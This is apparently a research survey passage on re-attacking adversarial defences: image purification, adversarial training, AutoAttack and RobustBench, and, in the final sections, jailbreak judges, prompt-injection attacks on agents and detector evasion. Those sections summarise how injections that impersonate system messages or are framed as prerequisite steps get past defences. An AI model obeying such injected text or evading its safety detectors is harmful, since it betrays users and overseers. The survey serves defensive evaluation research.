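The most prominent recent re-attacks target defences that clean images with a diffusion model. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. In DiffPure, the best-known of these defences, the defender adds noise to the incoming image to mask the attacker's changes. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. PixelDefend used the same idea earlier with an older kind of model.

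Purification defences such as DiffPure were hard to test. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, failed against them: the gradient vanished or exploded over the many cleaning steps, the computation needed too much memory, and the noise made every run different. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purification defence, found that earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure had been too weak.

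Randomness also affects how a tester should count successful attacks. Most papers cleaned each adversarial image once and recorded whether the classifier was right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image again. If the model gets an image wrong in 10% of runs, a single run will usually show no error, but the chance of at least one error in ten runs is 65%.

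In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in the earlier attacks. To save memory, attackers store only some of the intermediate images and recompute the rest for the backward pass. In earlier code, a rounding difference could make the recomputation use slightly different time steps from the original run, which gave the wrong gradient. Earlier attacks had also averaged over too few random draws. Kassis and colleagues fixed these problems and reran the tests on DiffPure.

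| How the tester counts a success for DiffPure | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in a single run | Earlier code | 62.11% |
| Correct in a single run | Corrected | 48.05% |
| Correct in all ten runs | Earlier code | 36.91% |
| Correct in all ten runs | Corrected | 17.19% |
| Correct in a majority vote of ten runs | Corrected | 39.45% |

The single-run and ten-run rows are not directly comparable, because the 48.05% comes from an attack with ten steps, while the ten-run tests allowed 100 steps. Within the ten-run tests, correcting the gradient cut accuracy by more than half. Changing the defence to use a majority vote recovered a good part of the lost accuracy.

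MimicDiffusion's accuracy fell the most. This newer method builds a clean image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. However, the attacker's gradient must pass through the guidance, and standard software leaves out that path by default, so the original attack had no useful gradient. A re-attack that restored the path reduced accuracy to 25.78% under a majority vote.

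Kassis and colleagues also dispute that a diffusion model returns any image to the range of natural ones, which was the reason people gave for trusting these defences. The diffusion model is a neural network, and its output depends on the image the attacker supplies. They prove that an ordinary gradient attack on the whole system effectively steers the cleaning process into producing an image the classifier gets wrong.

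Their strongest attack replaces the usual limit on each pixel with a limit on how different the two images look to people. It makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the added noise does not easily hide. Under this attack, DiffPure and a related defence kept between 0% and 3.13% accuracy, even with majority voting. This shows that robustness within a budget of 8/255 gives little protection against other changes people are equally unlikely to notice, though it does not refute claims about that budget.

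*TARO* (2026) presents a purification method and tests it with the smooth attack from DiffBreak. The attack reduced the robustness of two standard purification methods to 0.0%, while the new method remained substantially more robust. The test used 64 images and averaged over 20 random draws per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues had used 128 draws for the same kind of images. Fewer draws give a noisier gradient, so the result may overstate the defence's robustness. The test was also run by the people who designed the method.

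### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main approach that withstood attack in these studies. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model below 47%, and they found that its designers had already checked for all the signs of gradient masking. Cascade adversarial training, a similar method, also withstood attack, but its claimed robustness was much weaker.

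The likely reason is that PGD runs inside the training loop, against the current version of the model. If a component hides gradients, PGD fails during training in the same way as the tester's attack. The model then trains on weak examples and has no defence against strong ones.

Several defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding's reported accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30% when it was tested with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and fills them in, fell from 50% to 32% once the attacker averaged over the randomness, while adversarial training without ME-Net reached over 40% on the same type of network.

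Adversarial training gives limited protection and requires a lot of computation. At 47% accuracy, an attacker still succeeds on more than half of the images, on a task where an undefended network gets 95% of clean images right. If the search takes seven PGD steps, each training update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that the method was difficult to apply to ImageNet, which has much larger images and 1,000 classes. Combining it with other slow defences can make it impractical. Tramèr and colleagues did not test one version of ME-Net with adversarial training because the training would have taken around ten years of processor time.

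An adversarially trained model learns to resist only the kind of change it trains on. Athalye and colleagues cite evidence that training on limited changes to each pixel gives little protection against attacks limited by a different measure of distance. In their DiffPure tests, Kassis and colleagues' smooth attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 0.78%.

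## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

Experts re-attack only a few defences, and only after publication. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to shorten the cycle with a single strong test that every designer could run before publishing. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they argued that designers overrated their defences largely because the usual attacks had to be retuned for every model. Even papers that tried to follow published testing advice made mistakes. Their test, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose.

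### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The first two attacks are versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually stops rising after a few steps. Their version, Auto-PGD, runs for 100 steps and starts with a step size twice the budget. At set points during the run, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

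One version of Auto-PGD maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy fails when a model's logits are very large, because the gradient rounds to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. The other version therefore uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{w-z_y}{z_{\text{first}}-z_{\text{third}}}$$

Here *z_y* is the logit of the correct class, *w* is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so a defence can't disable this loss by scaling up its outputs. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time and tries the nine with the highest logits.

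The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, instead of the most damaging change within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so it can expose a model whose only defence is hiding them.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, and each one tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed. The final score therefore counts an image as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences under each attack, in per cent.

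| Defence | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

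Square Attack was the weakest of the four on the first three defences and the strongest on k-Winners-Take-All, whose gradients carry almost no information. FAB left that model at 79.28%, its clean accuracy. Across all the deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, Auto-PGD with the new loss was the most dependable attack and was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

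### The first large test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. For 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the designers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts, which required far more computation.

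They also ran nine tests on six models with random components, testing three of the models at two budgets each. For the other three, they averaged gradients over 20 draws, as in Expectation over Transformation. All nine scores were lower than the designers had reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack ran with the same settings against every defence, without adapting to any of them, and still found errors that the designers' own tests had missed. Many of the published overestimates of robustness therefore came from weak testing, not from any subtle property of the defence. If anything, the sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because some researchers did not reply to requests or could not supply a model or code. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

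### RobustBench's rules

The RobustBench leaderboard applies AutoAttack to models from many papers and ranks the results. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves instead of copying the designers' numbers. They ask for a public paper and a copy of the trained model, and they exclude three kinds of defence that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs. Thermometer encoding is an example.
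- Models that make random choices when they classify an image. This rules out random resizing and DiffPure.
- Models that run an optimisation loop for each input, as Defense-GAN does, because computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

Testing such defences properly takes an attack written for each one, so the maintainers excluded them to keep the ranking reliable. A defence's absence from the leaderboard does not show that it is weak. The maintainers acknowledge that the exclusion may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear.

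k-Winners-Take-All passed all three rules and still caused trouble. Its designers had reported 52.4% for the model on the leaderboard, and AutoAttack gave 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had removed more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is a known sign of gradient masking. They restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

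The leaderboard also has a "best known" column, which gives the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model, including with adaptive attacks. This column changes the ranking at the top. Bunzel names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%. MeanSparse adds an operation to a finished model that removes small deviations of its internal features from their average. Changes that small have no effect on the output, as in the rounding example in the previous section. An attack using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation reduced the model's accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks it second.

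Three other leaderboard entries also add a component to an existing robust model. The figures for all four, from RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and RobustBench for CIFAR-100, are:

| Existing model and added component | Existing model, AutoAttack | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 + MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 + MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
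| WideResNet-70-16 + Neural ODE block | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 + MeanSparse (CIFAR-100) | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every row, the addition raised the AutoAttack score, but a better attack then reduced accuracy to below that of the existing model. These results remove the evidence that the additions helped, but they don't prove that the additions did harm, because all the numbers are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The attack on the Neural ODE model was especially simple, because it included adversarial images made on the model that the Neural ODE model was built from. AutoAttack's warning applied to that model but not to the MeanSparse ones.

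### CIFAR-10 scores from 2018 to 2026

Sorting the leaderboard by publication date gives the best new entry for each year at the usual budget of 8/255. The scores come from the "best known" column.

| Year | Best new entry | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | A larger network and extra images |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Data augmentation and extra images |
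| 2022 | 65.79% | A redesigned network |
| 2023 | 71.07% | A modified network and 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | Compute-efficient training and 300 million synthetic images |

The record rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by less than eight over the next four years. In April 2026, the top result on RobustBench was still 73.71%, and the leaderboard listed nothing published in 2025 or 2026. Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher figure in 2025, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their adversarially trained vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs a lot of data, reached 74.97%, a figure measured with AutoAttack alone.

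The steady part of this progress comes from adversarial training with more data and larger networks. These gains are slow, but they have held up under repeated testing, unlike most of the ideas in the previous section.

### The estimated limit near 90%

The researchers behind the 73.71% model also estimated how far this approach can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic data, one of them becomes

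$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. *E* does not shrink, so it sets a limit that no amount of computing can pass. Converted to accuracy, the limit is about 90%.

Reaching human-level accuracy would be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. Their record model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

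The team also investigated why the limit is below 100%. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 adversarial images that the record model had got wrong. The team members' average accuracy was about 25 points lower on these images than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, as the model did, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

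Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer matched what people saw. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, which fooled both the model and most of the people. This contradicts the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

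The two estimates agree at 90%, but both are uncertain. The formula extrapolates across many orders of magnitude of computing, and the human figure comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study. The images were also designed to fool the network rather than those people. Even so, some of the gap between 73.71% and 100% is a fault in the test, because a model that scored 100% would have to give labels that people would call wrong.

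In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) also found diminishing returns when they compared 36 models under black-box attacks such as masks drawn over the image. On average, ten times as much training data reduced the attack success rate by only 3.2 points.

### Gradient masking by accident in TRADES

The best models on the leaderboard use a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which can fail in a way that ordinary PGD does not reveal. TRADES trains the network to label the clean image correctly and to give similar outputs for the clean and altered versions, rather than training it on the correct label for each altered image. A number β sets the weight of the similarity goal.

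Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, changing only the random seed between runs. The table compares two of these runs.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Normal run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
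| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

A designer who compared the two runs on clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would choose the masked run, which is about half as robust as the other. Many designers use PGD this way to decide which version of a network to keep.

TRADES rewards a network for producing similar outputs on clean and altered images. Li and colleagues found that a network can achieve this by making its loss surface so rugged that the training attack stops finding harmful changes, which hides gradients even though nobody added a component to do so. During such episodes, accuracy on the attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on the clean ones. Some networks later recovered without intervention.

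Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. Masking depended heavily on β and batch size. With β at 1, all ten runs were masked at every batch size tested. With β at 3, all ten were masked at a batch size of 128 images, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β at 6, one of ten runs was masked at the smallest batch size and none at the others.

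AutoAttack catches this problem, mostly through Square Attack, and the masked run would trigger the warning for a gap of more than 0.2 points. This is a strong reason to include a black-box attack in a standard suite.

### Checklists for masking

Some designers instead check for the five signs of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed. Later papers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

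Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection. This defence adds random noise inside the network, in amounts learned during training, and shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues tested it on an adversarially trained network with 100 ImageNet classes and a budget of 4/255. Under PGD with ten steps, the noise raised accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence.

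Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust a result, but their absence doesn't show that the result is sound. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged-gradient attack to the list, but they expect that some cases would still escape detection. AutoAttack's warning automates one item on the list, so it can also miss cases, as it did with the MeanSparse models.

### Dummy classes

The largest known failure of AutoAttack involves a defence that does not need to hide its gradients. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that up to 40% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images fool networks trained with several different methods. They concluded that requiring a network to put an image and its altered version in the same class is too strict. Their defence, DUCAT, gives every real class a dummy partner, so a network for ten classes has 20 outputs.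 Training steers clean images mainly towards the real class and altered ones towards its dummy. After training, a separate step converts a prediction of "dummy cat" to "cat".

AutoAttack tries to make any other output score higher than the correct one, and the dummy is the easiest to raise. Take a photograph of a cat, with these invented scores for three of the outputs:

| Image | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Final answer |
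|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 1 | Cat |
| After AutoAttack | 3 | 5 | 4 | Cat |
| After an adapted attack | 3 | 4 | 5 | Dog |

In the second row, "cat" no longer has the highest score, so AutoAttack counts the image as successfully attacked and stops attacking it. The defence then turns "dummy cat" back into "cat", and the tester records a correct answer. As with the inconsistent losses in the previous section, the attack is optimising for the wrong goal, so even a perfect search would fail.

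Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed the goal. With *K* real classes and the dummy for class *y* at position *y* + *K*, an attack succeeds only if

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i<0$$

which means that some other class must beat both the correct class and its dummy. Their attack, DAWA, maximises a weighted sum of two losses, one for each of these outputs:

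$$\alpha\,L(z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L(z,y+K),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

The weight α shifts the effort towards whichever of the two is currently higher. In the second row of the example, with *c* = 2, α is about 0.02, so almost all the effort goes into lowering "dummy cat". Yu and colleagues found that this gradual weighting worked better than a hard switch between the two.

They tested DUCAT with three kinds of adversarial training. The last column gives results for a longer version of DAWA, which takes 1,000 steps and also aims at specific wrong classes.

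| Model with DUCAT | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |

Against the first model, DAWA lowered accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. RobustBench lists a network of similar size, trained with a fast form of adversarial training and no dummy classes, at 43.21% robust accuracy. DUCAT therefore seems to have gained its high clean accuracy by losing robustness, which the AutoAttack score did not show.

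Wang and colleagues had argued that keeping the translation step outside the network's computation would make a real attacker's task harder. It should not under Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker who knows the design can carry out the same translation, and DAWA needed little more than that knowledge.

### Comparability and designing to the test

Before AutoAttack, each paper chose its own attack and settings, so a score of 50% in one paper could not be reliably compared with 45% in another. A shared suite makes the scores comparable and catches ordinary mistakes with little effort. It also reduces the conflict of interest when someone other than the defence's designer runs it. Purely adaptive testing has not been a practical substitute on this scale. Croce and colleagues found that an earlier site, RobustML, which relied entirely on outside researchers to submit attacks, did not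 receive submissions often enough.

A fixed suite also lets designers tailor new defences to a known attack. Even a group acting in good faith, if it tries many ideas and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score, will tend to select ideas that interfere with AutoAttack, along with any that improve the model. Croce and colleagues foresaw this and invited adaptive attacks, but the reliability of the "best known" column depends on people writing strong attacks.

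Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, lists the reliability of fixed attack suites among the field's open disputes and describes an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The RobustBench leaderboard suggests that reliability depends on the kind of model. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the extra attacks recorded there lowered the AutoAttack score by at most 0.13 points. For the four models with an added component, the drop was between 2 and 7 points, and for DUCAT with standard adversarial training it was 29. An AutoAttack score is therefore most reliable for a plain network trained in a familiar way, while a defence that uses a new mechanism needs an attack written for it.

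## Re-attacks on language-model defences by optimisers and people

An attacker who targets an image classifier can follow its gradient, and a tester can see at once whether the label has changed. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that with language models it is harder to find strong attacks and to tell whether an attack has worked.

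### Discrete text and undefined harm

Pixel values can change in small steps, but text consists of tokens (words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary), and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. GCG partly overcomes this by using the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then trying a batch of them and keeping the best. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random search. They think human experts often produce the best attacks on language models, whereas optimisation produced the best attacks on image classifiers.

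The attacker also needs a quantity to optimise, but nobody has a formula for harmfulness. Attackers commonly substitute the probability that the model begins its answer with a phrase agreeing to the request, though a model can begin that way and then write nothing useful.

The threat model also lacks a natural limit like the perturbation budget for images. A developer wants a language model never to give dangerous instructions, whatever the prompt, so an attacker may use any text. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think this absolute requirement makes jailbreaks conceptually easier to prevent, because the model has to avoid one kind of behaviour on every input, while a classifier must still be able to give every possible answer for the right inputs.

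Developers of commercial models often patch them against newly reported attacks without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system.

### Automated judges

Jailbreak tests produce too many answers for people to read, so testers usually have another model decide which ones are harmful. Rando and colleagues list several faults in these judges. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack can fool both the judge and the model being tested. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge will score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

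Even a fairly good judge can distort the result if successful attacks are rare. If α is the true success rate, the judge reports

$$\alpha\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers it recognises and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. With a true rate of 5%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the reported rate is 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, almost three times too high.

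*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400. The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attacker who gets only harmless answers in 90 attempts still has about a 60% chance of a recorded success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this build-up of false positives through repeated sampling as a form of "judge-hacking" that earlier research had not examined.

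Judges can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the answers specifically to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers, then attacked the judges. Superficial changes fooled a purpose-built classifier at most 6.7% of the time, but GCG, using the classifier's weights, reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts. Gao recommends that papers report how often their judge agrees with people on a labelled sample.

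Tests of prompt injection on agents avoid much of this difficulty because the tester can check whether the agent sent the money or forwarded the file.

### Fixed lists of old attacks

Most papers on language-model defences have not used strong attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that designers commonly use static attacks that worked on an earlier model, or generic ones such as GCG with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier.

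Testing against a stored list of attacks can reveal little about how a model will fare against an adaptive attacker. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work, such as reading email and booking travel, and some of the text it reads contains injected instructions. The benchmark's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have had an attack success rate of 0%. An adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the same cases.

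*RAISED* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, is unusually careful to claim robustness only to static attacks. It also reports a test with an adaptive optimiser, but the optimiser never received a signal that would let it improve its attempts, so the paper does not present its failure as evidence of robustness.

### Gradient attacks on eight agent defences

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe their study as the first of its kind for agents. They assumed an attacker with white-box access to the agent, the defence and all the prompts. Each attack placed an optimised string next to the injected instruction, and they chose the optimiser to suit the defence.

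| Defence | How it works | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | A classifier screens the text that tools return | GCG against agent and detector together |
| Language-model detector | A model answers whether the text contains an attack | GCG against agent and detector together |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model finds very improbable | AutoDAN, which produces readable strings |
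| Warning | Tells the agent to ignore outside instructions | GCG |
| Delimiters | Puts marks around outside text | GCG |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | GCG |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites outside text before the agent reads it | GCG in two stages |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains the agent on attacks that it resisted | GCG |

To get past a detector, they minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

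$$\alpha\,L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{detect}}$$

To get past a detector, Zhan and colleagues optimised a string to make the agent more likely to call the attacker's tool and the detector more confident that the text was harmless. This is the same idea as merging an image classifier with its detector. Paraphrasing needed a different approach, because rewording destroys an optimised string. They first found a string that made the agent obey, then a second one that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the first.

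The tests used 100 cases on two small agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and one on Llama 3 8B. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. The trained detector caught 61% of plain injections, but only 1% of the tailored ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

The Llama agent obeyed only 9% of plain injections without any defence, so these figures reflect optimised strings strengthening the attack in general as well as helping it past the defence. For two of the defences, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings optimised without the defence in mind. On the Llama agent, these succeeded 22% of the time against the perplexity filter and 8% against paraphrasing. Strings tailored to each defence succeeded 61% and 54% of the time, so most of the attack's success came from the adaptation.

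The attack strings steered only the agent's first action, but stealing data takes two, one to fetch the data and one to send it away. With the defences in place, the strings raised the average success rate on the Vicuna agent from 48% to 90% for the first step, but only from 64% to 75% for the second. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defences or measure how the defences affected normal work.

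### The break and repair of JBShield

Derya and Sunar went through an entire cycle in one paper, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). JBShield is a jailbreak detector that examines a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. It gives each prompt a "toxic" score, which measures resemblance to harmful requests, and a "jailbreak" score, which measures resemblance to known jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if

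$$s_{\text{toxic}}\ge T_{\text{toxic}}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{jailbreak}}\ge T_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

JBShield's designers had reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, even for a version of GCG aimed at the two scores. They didn't describe that attack's loss in detail or release its code, so Derya and Sunar could not check why it had failed.

An attacker only has to get one score below its threshold to defeat the rule. Derya and Sunar tried lowering the toxic score, suppressing the activations associated with refusal, and doing both at once. They report success as a share of the prompts for which the optimiser produced an attack string. The last column converts this to a share of all 100 requests.

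| What the attack suppresses | Strings produced | Success rate among them | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Derya and Sunar conclude that a strong attack needs both parts, but counted over all requests, lowering the toxic score alone did just as well in these runs. Both results contradict the published claim of 0%. JBShield also has a component that alters the model's activations to steer it back towards safe answers. With this switched on, the combined attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time. When the detector was recalibrated on different amounts of data, the success rate against it ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

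Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely the activations align with the direction associated with refusal. It does this at three layers and for the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then measures how unusual these numbers are with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(\mathbf{f}(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{f}(x)-\mu)}$$

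Here **f**(*x*) is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for a group of ordinary prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers in that group vary together. RTV calculates a prompt's distance from a harmless group and from an openly harmful one, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. An openly harmful request can therefore pass the detector, and the model is expected to refuse it.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. That was a static test, so Derya and Sunar also wrote two new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. Both added a loss term that pulled the 15 numbers towards the harmless group. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. Evading RTV conflicts with getting the model to comply, because making the model stop refusing moves its activations away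 from the harmless pattern.

The 7% comes from runs capped at 600 steps. The average run lasted 514 steps, so most must have reached the limit or come close to it. Longer runs might raise the figure, as they did for the image defence Ensemble Diversity.

An attacker who knew RTV's design might use PAIR instead of GCG. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites a request in natural prose, producing prompts with activations close to the harmless pattern. RTV detected only 58% of these prompts, while JBShield detected 77%. Derya and Sunar acknowledge this weakness, and also that they tested only one model. They also note that other researchers have broken detectors based on the same distance measure by optimising the model's input numerically instead of choosing tokens. It is not known whether RTV would resist that kind of attack.

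### A general attack loop

Both studies used gradients, which require the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with words. Their re-attack study appeared in October 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026. The team comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and includes Carlini and Tramèr, who also worked on the image studies.

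They describe almost all attacks on language models as the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score them by running them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method or the pool of candidates, and repeat.

Most of their automated results come from two versions of this loop. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes an attack, receives the target's response and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions for each test case, and training then adjusts its weights to favour attacks that scored well. The model also receives the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence.

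The search version does not change the attacking model's weights. It keeps a varied pool of past attempts and shows some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes eight new ones at a time. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no score would not distinguish near misses from other failures. The search could query the target up to 800 times.

Optimisers can also exploit faults in the scoring. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, but the higher score was not evidence of how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

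### Twelve defences in four families

**Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. AgentDojo's static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user, which repeating the user's request does not contradict. A third defence, RPO, adds a protective prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning succeeded against it in 98% of cases and GCG in 96%.

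Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to ignore instructions in outside data. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%, and attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The attacks often imitated a developer's system messages. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to image models trained on fixed or weak attacks, which also failed once the attacker adapted.

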